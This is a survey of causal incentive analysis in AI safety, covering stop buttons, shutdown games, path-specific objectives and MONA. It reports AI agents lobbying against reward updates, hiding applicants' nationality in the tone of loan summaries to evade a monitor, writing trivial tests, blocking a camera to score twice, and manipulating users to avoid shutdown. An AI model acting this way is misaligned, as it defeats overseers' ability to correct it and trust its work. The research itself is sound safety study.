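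This explains the mismatch but does not remove it. If a diagram shows no path by which something could go wrong, the system may lack such a path, or its designers may not have specified that part yet. For example, the household robot's mistake about clean floors arose in the inference step, which CIRL leaves open. The contrast between CIRL and reward modeling is more reliable. Both diagrams show states, actions and rewards at each step, and the difference in how preferences reach the reward holds however the agent does its inference.

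### One diagram for two agents

A year after the debate, Koen Holtman (2020) described a case in which the contents of a box were decisive. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, an agent's users can upload a new reward function through an input terminal. Without a safeguard, the agent may try to influence what they upload.

Holtman simulated such an agent running a car factory for 25 time steps. The factory can build ten cars per step, and at first a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people upload a function that makes each petrol car worth −2. The agent can delay this by building one fewer petrol car in a step, which loses it 2, and using the resources to lobby. Each step of delay lets it earn 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. The agent lobbied at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. When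 lobbying was powerful enough, the people never uploaded the new function.

Holtman's safety layer compensates the agent when the function changes:

compensation = value of the future under the old function − value of the future under the new function.

With two steps left and no discounting, the agent can get 40 under the old function and 20 under the new one, so the compensation is 20. Its total is 40 with or without the upload, so it gains nothing by delaying the upload, and in the simulation it never lobbied.

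Holtman then drew a causal influence diagram of the agent with the safety layer and found that it fitted the agent without the layer just as well. The compensation is a term in the reward formula, so adding it changes no arrows. In both agents, actions can affect the people who use the terminal, and the terminal affects the reward, so an evaluator could not use the graph to rule out an incentive to interfere. The graph would not make the unprotected agent look safe, but it would not show the safety layer's benefit either.

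*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) solved the problem by drawing each agent twice. The "learning world" diagram shows the real environment, the agent's actions, and the growing record of observations from which the agent learns to predict what happens next. The "planning world" diagram starts from the current state and defines the best policy using those predictions and a reward function. The agent then takes the action this policy specifies.

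A safety measure can now appear as a difference between the two diagrams. In Holtman's design, a stop button works only in the learning world. In the planning world, pressing it doesn't stop the agent, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. The design also stops the agent after a fixed time, or if its expected utility in the planning world rises above a set limit, which could indicate a sudden growth in power.

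Holtman points out that an indirect incentive can remain. Suppose the agent gets a reward for making paperclips and considers threatening people to make them help. If it predicts that the threat will work better when they can't reach the button, it has a reason to block their access first. The planning world then contains a path from blocking access to the button, through people's behavior, to the number of paperclips. The second diagram shows that one reason to interfere with the button is gone, but the agent could still interfere for another.

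### Whether the system pursues the utility in the diagram

Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". If all learning happens before deployment, the deployed system follows a fixed policy and receives no rewards, although its diagram still contains reward nodes. They justify including these nodes by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as an agent with goals when doing so predicts its behavior well. The utility then need not correspond to anything physical, such as a number in the machine's memory.

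The stance is informative only if the utility is not derived from the behavior it is supposed to predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that one can make any behavior count as rational by inventing a reward function that rewards exactly that behavior. The 2019 researchers avoided this problem by taking the utility from training. They wrote that a deployed agent acts as if it were still optimizing its training reward.

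A forum reader objected to this claim, citing work by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The reader said that the objective one could infer from a trained agent's behavior often differs from its training objective. The researchers accepted the point and said they should probably weaken their claim.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. If someone moved the coin to the left, a diagram with the coin as the utility would predict the wrong behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the broader point that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

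If the utility is wrong, the diagram no longer predicts what the finished system will do, but it still shows what training rewards. For example, a stock forecaster that receives its reward after traders have read its forecast will get more reward for self-fulfilling predictions, whatever goal it ends up with. Training will reinforce those predictions whenever the forecaster happens to make them.

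### Do trained language models pursue reward?

For a language model trained with reinforcement learning, the obvious utility is the score an automated grader gives its answers. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested how far models pursue what they believe a grader rewards.

One experiment trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of synthetic documents. One set of documents described a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then did a coding exercise in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the task. The larger the difference between the copies' choices, the more the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

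The researchers used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The experiments had to specify both parties' preferences. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other party wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whose wishes the models were following.

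Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training continued. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

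The experiment changes a model's beliefs about what earns reward and checks whether its decisions change accordingly, much like the causal test for agents that the working group developed. For the promise task, a diagram with the grader's approval as the utility describes the early checkpoint poorly and the late one well, so the diagram's fit changed during a single training run.

It may also change with the task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, since a model might think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. Their test also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. In a diagram, approval is the utility for the first model and a step toward the utility for the second. The two models behave alike while a grader is watching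 but could behave very differently once approval no longer helps with the other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several similar goals plausible.

Earlier evidence came from what models wrote in their reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about a task's rewards, grading or oversight, which they call metagaming. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased during capabilities training of o3 and newer models, in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the same period of training. A critical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show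 metagaming at all.

Later training may also weaken the tendency. In the results discussed under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than either training checkpoint, and a reader concluded that safety training was probably the reason. The 2026 evidence supports using reward as the utility for some models on some tasks, but not for trained models in general.

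### Competence and knowledge of the situation

The 2019 diagrams assume that the agent knows the framework it is in. Everitt and colleagues say it may know this because its algorithm was designed for that framework, as Q-learning was for Markov decision processes, or because it had already practiced in similar settings. They acknowledge that limited rationality and inputs designed to fool the system are not prominent in such an analysis. They also find it hard to model a system that starts out like an agent and becomes less goal-directed by accident or by modifying itself.

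Suppose the recommender is only approximately optimal, and its average result is within 0.05 of the best possible. In the original design, polarizing posts earned 0.8 and matching posts 0.6. If it shows polarizing posts to a share p of users, then

0.8 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) ≥ 0.75,

so p is at least three-quarters. In the redesigned version, polarizing posts earn 0.4 and matching posts 0.6, and the corresponding condition is

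0.4 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) ≥ 0.55,

so p is at most one-quarter. The redesign still makes a large difference, but up to a quarter of users could see polarizing posts from a system with no incentive to change their opinions. With a less competent system, the guarantee would be weaker still.

Computing an exactly optimal policy is usually intractable, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* holds that perfect learning is generally impossible in complex real environments. The paper therefore defines a "reasonable" learner as one whose predictions eventually become good enough for the application. More training does not always bring a system closer to the behavior its diagram suggests. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, Q-learning settled on a policy that ignored the supervisor's interventions, even though avoiding them would have earned more reward.

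A theoretical result gives reason to expect more capable systems to understand their surroundings. Jon Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model to generalize robustly when conditions change, and the Causal Incentives Working Group lists this result among its work. Carey replies that real AI systems are not fully general and cannot respond well to every possible change, so they don't always have such a model. Even when they do, their designers may be unable to read it, because the knowledge is spread over many of the network's weights.

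Some models can detect when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of this awareness rose from 1–2 percent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behavior increased when the awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. An accurate diagram of these models needs a variable for whether the situation is a test, with an information link from it to the model's decision. Without that link, an evaluator would wrongly expect behavior in tests to carry over to deployment.

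Models can also be mistaken about their situation. Højmark and colleagues note that current models sometimes wrongly believe that a grader is present, or misjudge what the grader rewards. To predict such a model's behavior, a diagram must represent the situation the model believes it is in, as Holtman's planning world does.

### Presence and strength

Even an optimal system may respond to a variable on which it has no response incentive. Suppose the grade predictor is rewarded for exactly correct predictions, and applicants from a certain school are equally likely to get a grade of 60 or 70, regardless of gender. Predicting 60 for all the women and 70 for all the men is right half the time, which is as good as any other policy. This optimal policy treats men and women differently even though there is no response incentive on gender, so someone still has to check the policy as well as the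 diagram.

When an incentive is possible, the diagram does not show how strong it is. If polarizing posts earned 0.601 instead of 0.8, the recommender's diagram would look the same, but a slightly imperfect system might never find the advantage. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its results don't help compare the strength of incentives. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues call the all-or-nothing answer a limitation and suggest further work on when an agent will respond appropriately.

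In a second version of Holtman's car factory, whether the agent lobbies to delay the upload depends on how much delay each step of lobbying produces, even though the diagram's arrows stay the same. If the factory goes on making petrol cars for three steps after the upload, people decide that it is faulty and disable the petrol equipment. The safety layer bases its compensation on an imagined future in which the agent keeps following the old function, so people disable the equipment in that future too. An earlier upload would make this happen sooner and lower the agent's total, which can give the agent a reason to delay the upload despite the compensation. In the simulations, the agent lobbied when each step of lobbying delayed the upload by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps, but not when the delay was 0.3 steps or less, or 1 or more.

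Carey concludes that researchers should start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. For example, if the problem is getting an AI system to explain its decisions, response incentives could identify which observations affect an optimal decision. To treat the problem fully, researchers would also have to measure how much each observation matters and find out whether the system can explain itself at all.

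### Quantities that no experiment can measure

Measuring the strength of an incentive can be impossible even in principle. Carey notes that the definitions of response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives all rely on counterfactuals.

Suppose a site shows polarizing posts to one random group of users and inert posts to another, and half of each group ends up with extreme opinions. The polarizing posts may have made no difference to anyone, or they may have made every user extreme who would otherwise have been moderate, and vice versa. If the distance between a moderate and an extreme opinion is 1, the average impact on a user is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. As with Carey's two models of the lawn, no experiment can distinguish the two cases.

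The agent's own causal model may not provide the answer. The result by Richens and Everitt implies only that a robust agent can predict the effects of interventions. Carey sees less reason to expect such an agent to know the answers to questions about situations that cannot occur together. Carey suggests either assuming that certain variables are independent or finding new definitions that are easier to test. Ruling out an incentive is less of a problem because it requires only the graph's arrows.

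### Paul Christiano's objections

In a 2021 forum Q&A, a participant asked Paul Christiano how valuable the research on causal incentives was. He thought it was worthwhile to analyze deployed reinforcement learning systems this way and to get researchers in that field to think formally about such questions, but he had three doubts about relying on the results.

The first objection was that the approach seemed to miss many important incentives. In Christiano's example, one agent predicts the world and another chooses actions to get favorable predictions from the first. The combined system has an incentive to manipulate the world, but this seemed hard to express in the formalism. A member of the working group agreed that important incentives were missing and expected diagrams with several agents to handle this case.

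Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in their 2023 post, which arises in a common reinforcement learning design called actor-critic. The actor chooses an action, and the critic gives the action a score. The actor's utility is the score, and no path leads from the action through the state of the world to the score, so the criterion for a single agent rules out an incentive to control the state. But training adjusts the critic until its scores match the actual rewards. The actor then chooses actions that lead to rewarding states, as if it did have the incentive. This error is worse than a false alarm because the criterion rules out something that happens. The post recommends using the single-decision criteria only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change under consideration.

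Christiano also doubted that a yes-or-no answer would be enough. He thought safety researchers would need to know in much more detail how agents respond to their incentives, and that once they knew this, they might no longer need a general framework. The working group member agreed that researchers sometimes need to know something more specific, such as whether a particular decision causes a particular outcome.

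Finally, Christiano expected that most systems people want to deploy would have some problematic control incentives, so the analysis could not serve as a filter. The group's member strongly agreed that removing all of them was infeasible. The more modest goal was to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and show with proof either how to remove the incentive to influence them or why this is impossible under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility could justify putting resources into learning-based approaches.

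## New designs and safety arguments built on incentive analysis

In 2022, members of the working group published a general method for removing an agent's incentive to influence a chosen variable, such as a shutdown button. In 2023, they worked out what else a shutdown button needs to protect people. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a training method that extends similar reasoning to everything that happens after an agent's current action.

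### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and an agent that deliberately influenced it could easily do harm. A user's political opinions are delicate because a reward for them would have to rank them, which may be unethical. A market price can be delicate because the law may forbid anyone to move it on purpose. The reward function is delicate because a penalty for rewriting it is useless if the agent can rewrite the penalty too.

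Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward formula isn't enough, because opinions affect clicks and clicks earn reward. Farquhar and colleagues instead change which effects of an action count. Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under consideration, and ā a default action. The two objectives are

ordinary objective: expected utility of a, with Z as it would be after a

path-specific objective: expected utility of a, with Z as it would be after ā.

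The path-specific objective counts the effects of the action along every causal path except those through Z. In the diagram, this means deleting the arrows by which the action reaches Z. There is then no instrumental control incentive on Z, because no path leads from the action through Z to utility.

In their simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay in the way. The short route is then worth 0, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. It has no incentive to influence the person's position, so it also has no reason to pull them out.

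Designers must decide what would have happened to Z by default. They can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how Z usually changes on its own, or hold Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues showed that several earlier remedies proposed for different problems fit this pattern.

| Earlier remedy | Delicate variable | Value used in place of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the current reward function | Reward function | Its present value |
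| Predicting clicks from a user's original opinions | User's opinions | Their original value |
| Imagining the feedback that a safe policy would receive | Reward function | Its value under the safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | Process that produces the reward | Its value after a separately sampled action |

The remedies also share a weakness that Farquhar and colleagues say nobody had acknowledged. Removing the incentive to influence Z makes a system safe only if the agent is then unlikely to damage Z by accident. The paper calls such a variable stable and compares it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut even if someone uses it as a mallet. One bad outcome can show that a variable is unstable, but proving one stable remains an open problem.

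### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. It had ten types of users and ten types of articles, and small neural networks learned to recommend articles that users would click on. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became slightly more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection favored networks that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

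The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but allowed the networks to build loyalty, so they calculated the selection score as if tastes had followed a default course. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 steps each. All three ways of setting the default reduced the change in users' tastes, caused no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended.

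Users' tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because an accurate recommender keeps showing a user the same topics. Tastes were therefore not stable in this simulation, and removing the incentive to change them only partly protected users.

The researchers could calculate the default course because they had the rules of the simulation. On a real site, experiments alone cannot measure path-specific effects that unfold over several steps. Designers would need further assumptions, and a predictor built on wrong assumptions could bring back the manipulation, as Armstrong and Gorman had warned.

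The diagram led directly to this design. The method deletes arrows from a diagram and trains the agent to do well in what remains. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) cites it as a use of incentive analysis to design safer objectives. The basic idea dates to 2016, when Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent could maximize a quantity while ignoring its effects through a chosen channel. The 2022 framework explained Taylor's proposal and the remedies in the table only after the fact, but it uncovered an assumption they all relied on.

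### Shutdown games

Taylor also applied the idea to shutdown, proposing an agent that ignores its own influence on whether people tell it to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, examined whether this and similar proposals would keep people safe. Since 2015, safety researchers had called a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction without manipulating the people who give it, but they had no formal definition that showed why corrigibility would protect anyone.

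Carey and Everitt study a class of diagrams that Carey's thesis calls shutdown games. The AI system makes two decisions, with a human's instruction between them:

first decision → instruction → second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

The first decision can influence whether the human asks the system to stop, and the second is the system's response. Shutdown has its own node because a system that tries to obey may still fail to stop, for example if its first decision created other agents that keep running.

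The main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half its users gain 1 unit of utility if the conversation continues, the other half lose 3, and stopping is worth 0 to everyone. If every user who would lose tells the chatbot to stop, and it does, the average utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. This result depends on three conditions.

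- **Obedience:** the system shuts down with probability 1 if someone requests it. A chatbot that opens a new window whenever a user closes the old one keeps everybody talking, and the average falls to ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, continuing has lower expected utility than stopping. A chatbot that deceives dissatisfied users into staying also brings the average to −1.
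- **Caution:** the human's expected utility if the system shuts down is at least 0. Suppose the chatbot first takes over its users' appointments and records, so that losing it would cost them 4. Users who lose 3 by continuing are now right not to stop it, and the average is again −1.

The proof that these conditions are enough is short. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system stops. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Therefore

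expected utility ≥ expected utility if the system always shut down ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. The guarantee concerns the overall balance, so it leaves room for some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

A system could also get good results without obeying, by working out for itself when it should stop. For example, a chatbot could manipulate what the user says, do the opposite, and still stop exactly when the user would really want it to. But if the user came to care only about the chatbot doing as it was told, the same behavior would give an expected utility of −1. Carey and Everitt proved that a system continues to do at least as well as shutting down, across all changes in values and behavior that leave the human vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.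 This supports obedience even when a system is good at guessing what people want.

### How earlier shutdown proposals fare

Carey and Everitt then compared three earlier proposals with these conditions.

| Proposal | Obedience | Vigilance and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only for requests people actually make, and only if the system can still stop | Has to be assumed |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if some policy makes it possible | Has to be assumed |
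| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Not guaranteed if the system misjudges the person | Not guaranteed |

Utility indifference compensates the system for a shutdown request, as the safety layer does in Holtman's car factory. At its first decision, the system plans as though no request will come. This gives it no reason to prevent a request, but also no reason to prepare for one, so it may create other agents that nobody can stop. Taylor's proposal, causal indifference, corrects this by evaluating each policy once in a world where the request arrives and once in a world where it doesn't, then adding the two scores. The system then gains by staying able to stop.

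Both methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the human's instruction, but they can still fail because manipulation may increase the system's reward for some other reason. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the human gives the system extra reward regardless of the instruction. Some people who want the system to stop then fail to say so. The human's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the system had stopped immediately. As with the recommender, the harm is a side effect that the incentive analysis does not rule out.

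A CIRL system tries to maximize the human's utility directly, so it fails if its model of human behavior is wrong. In one example, an operator wants one of three actions, and manipulation scrambles the operator's report of which one. The system considers two theories of how the scrambling works. It manipulates the operator and decodes the report using the theory it thinks more likely, expecting to do better than by obeying. If that theory is wrong, the expected utility is −⅔. A system that obeyed the operator without manipulation would get ⅔ under either theory.

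Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes reward subject to all three conditions, so it finds a policy that satisfies them if one exists. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. A designer who could write that down could have the system maximize it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalizing actions that are hard to reverse. It is unknown how close these come to ensuring vigilance, which the theorem requires with probability 1.

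The diagram gave Carey and Everitt a common setting in which to test, side by side, proposals that their inventors had stated in different terms. The safety argument depends on probabilities and utilities, not on the arrows alone, because safe and dangerous systems can have the same path from first decision to utility. Carey and Everitt ran no experiments with AI systems.

### Optimizing one step at a time

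The shutdown guarantee requires a human who asks the system to stop whenever stopping would be better. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses the case where people cannot tell that anything is wrong. Sebastian Farquhar was also the lead author of the paper on path-specific objectives.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an early action if it leads to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why it does. An agent can therefore learn a plan whose first step undermines the evaluation of a later one. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of the action:

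ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only one whose individual steps look promising to the overseer. The overseer may commission research, consult a prediction market or ask the agent to explain itself. The only restriction is that the overseer must not wait to see what the action leads to.

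The paper's Theorem 3.1 states the difference in terms of incentives. Let sᵢ be the state that action i leads to, rᵢ the immediate reward, Aᵢ the approval, and T the last step. When the agent takes action i, it has an instrumental control incentive on

ordinary reinforcement learning: sᵢ, …, s_T and rᵢ, …, r_T

MONA: sᵢ, rᵢ and Aᵢ only.

The proof applies the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*. In the diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the action through each later state to a later reward. In MONA's diagram the action still affects later states, but later rewards are no longer utility nodes, and no later state has an arrow to the immediate reward or the approval.

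The idea of training an agent on approval instead of outcomes goes back to Paul Christiano's work in 2014. The paper presents the diagrams as a way to formalize an argument it has already made in words, and its acknowledgments thank Everitt for conversations about applying the framework. Incentive analysis therefore seems to have given MONA a precise safety argument rather than its original design. The argument depends on the diagram having no arrow from a later state to the approval, since a single one would restore the incentive.

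### Four test environments

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback to isolate the effect of MONA's shorter horizon. Two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The data contained 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

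After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. For one list-sorting problem, it repeated the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The ordinary model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests, a result that held across ten runs of each method. The MONA model also wrote trivial tests during training, but reward from the second step could not reinforce them.

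The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarized an application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. The researchers generated the data so that an applicant's income and expenses indicated the right answer 70 percent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

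With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored nearly 1 and received almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same facts in a more negative tone for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. Swapping the nationalities alone sharply lowered its score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task after the first box, unless the agent has blocked its view with another box. Blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes earns nearly twice as much as doing the task properly. Data released with the paper, which Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analyzed, give these final rates:

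| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected an agent that, at the start of training, blocked the camera every time, so the method doesn't work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the trick. However, the approval in this environment came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the test provides little evidence about overseers who don't know what good behavior looks like. The researchers did add random errors to the approval. Agents with less reliable approval needed to look further ahead to do well, which made tampering more likely.

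A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the missing arrow. In the loan environment, they had a separate, unchanging model make a decision from each summary, and used the result of that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. A path now ran from the summary through the other model's decision to the approval, so hiding the nationality there raised the approval within a single step.

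Less obvious forms of approval can have the same effect. If the overseer consulted a prediction market about which summaries would lead to good loan decisions, traders might notice the hidden clue and bet on it without telling anyone. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack.

If approval came from a model trained to predict outcomes, the problem with actor-critic systems would return. Training would keep adjusting the approval to match what happened later, even though the diagram of a single action would contain no arrow from later states to the approval. MONA's rules exclude approval inferred from outcomes, but a designer who relied on the diagram alone could miss why.

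### Influencing the approver

Theorem 3.1 leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval itself by making an action look better than it is, and MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a forum post also called *MONA*, say that some of their programming agents wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. This hack took one step, and a penalty for long programs removed its advantage. Their case for MONA assumes that people can judge single actions more easily than long plans, and that a hack confined to one action usually does less damage than one spread over several. Designers therefore have to keep each step small, which may become a severe constraint for very capable systems.

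A reader of the post asked how this would work for a general-purpose agent that operates a computer, and suspected that training would produce actions that impress the judges but accomplish nothing. One reply argued that a system at or below human level would be inefficient but still useful, because an overseer who wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table could correct the mistake at the next step. Another reply argued that fooling a person about one step is harder than fooling them about the result of several weeks' work. These answers are reasonable for present systems but less reassuring for the strongly superhuman systems MONA is meant for, which might be able to make almost any single step look good.

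The paper also stresses that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behavior. The steps that look best to an overseer could happen to add up to a reward hack. An agent might also acquire goals that differ from its reward and use one action to commit itself to pursuing them later. The theorem would not apply to those goals.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from trained classifiers. The best version never tampered with the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe. One of the classifiers also had to predict whether an action belonged to a reward hack,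 but MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognize one. Heath's comparison of ordinary reinforcement learning with the original MONA used the released data, so it confirms the published figures but doesn't independently repeat the experiment at full scale.

### The cost in performance

MONA gives up good plans that people don't understand along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still improve on human performance to some extent. If the overseer's approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

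In January 2025 the researchers thought this drawback was too great for the systems of the time, because people could probably detect and correct those systems' reward hacking before it did serious harm. They recommended better monitoring first. MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that reward hacking became increasingly evident over the following months. In one set of figures the report reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and still 70 percent after an explicit request not to do it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe MONA as an alternative strategy that their DeepMind team has explored, but do not report using it in production.

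## The 2023 causal foundations sequence and the turn to a theory of agency

All the safety arguments described so far start from a diagram in which someone has already marked an agent's decisions and utilities. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, pointed out that researchers often marked these without much justification, and that a mistake could lead to wrong conclusions about safety. To correct this, they first had to define an agent.

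They worried about cases such as the actor-critic design, in which an actor follows a critic's scores. Paul Christiano had raised this case in private correspondence in 2019, two years before the forum discussion. If a researcher draws only the critic as an agent, the analysis misses the system's incentive to influence the world. Drawing the actor and the critic as two agents is accurate, but then the single-agent criteria don't apply. Drawing the pair as one agent is also accurate, and it reveals the missing incentive. The 2021 theory included no way to choose among the three diagrams.

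Language models made the question more pressing because nobody can tell from their design alone whether they pursue goals, or which ones. The designer of a Q-learning system, by contrast, can usually say what its decisions and rewards are.

### A definition based on adaptation

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, a system is an agent if its behavior can be described more briefly by naming a goal. That definition could wrongly count the rock as an agent because it is based only on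 what a system actually does.

A thermostat is a harder case because it will not adapt if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent under this definition, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

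Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it means that applying the test to a finished system mostly reveals what training selected for. Language models are a partial exception because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, people can teach them some things in a prompt.

### Testing a mouse

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, which is the decision D. The ground is icy, so its position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The value of choosing right is therefore

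p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and the value of choosing left is 0.3.

The ordinary diagram is D → X → U. A mechanized causal graph adds a second node for each variable, which represents how that variable depends on its parents. Here the three extra nodes are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness p and the cheese distribution q. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first can change the second even when all other mechanisms stay fixed. To find these arrows, an experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse many runs to learn about the change, and then checks whether its policy is different.

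| Experiment | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

The graph therefore has arrows from both p and q to the policy. They run in the opposite direction to the ordinary arrows, because the consequences of the decision shape the policy.

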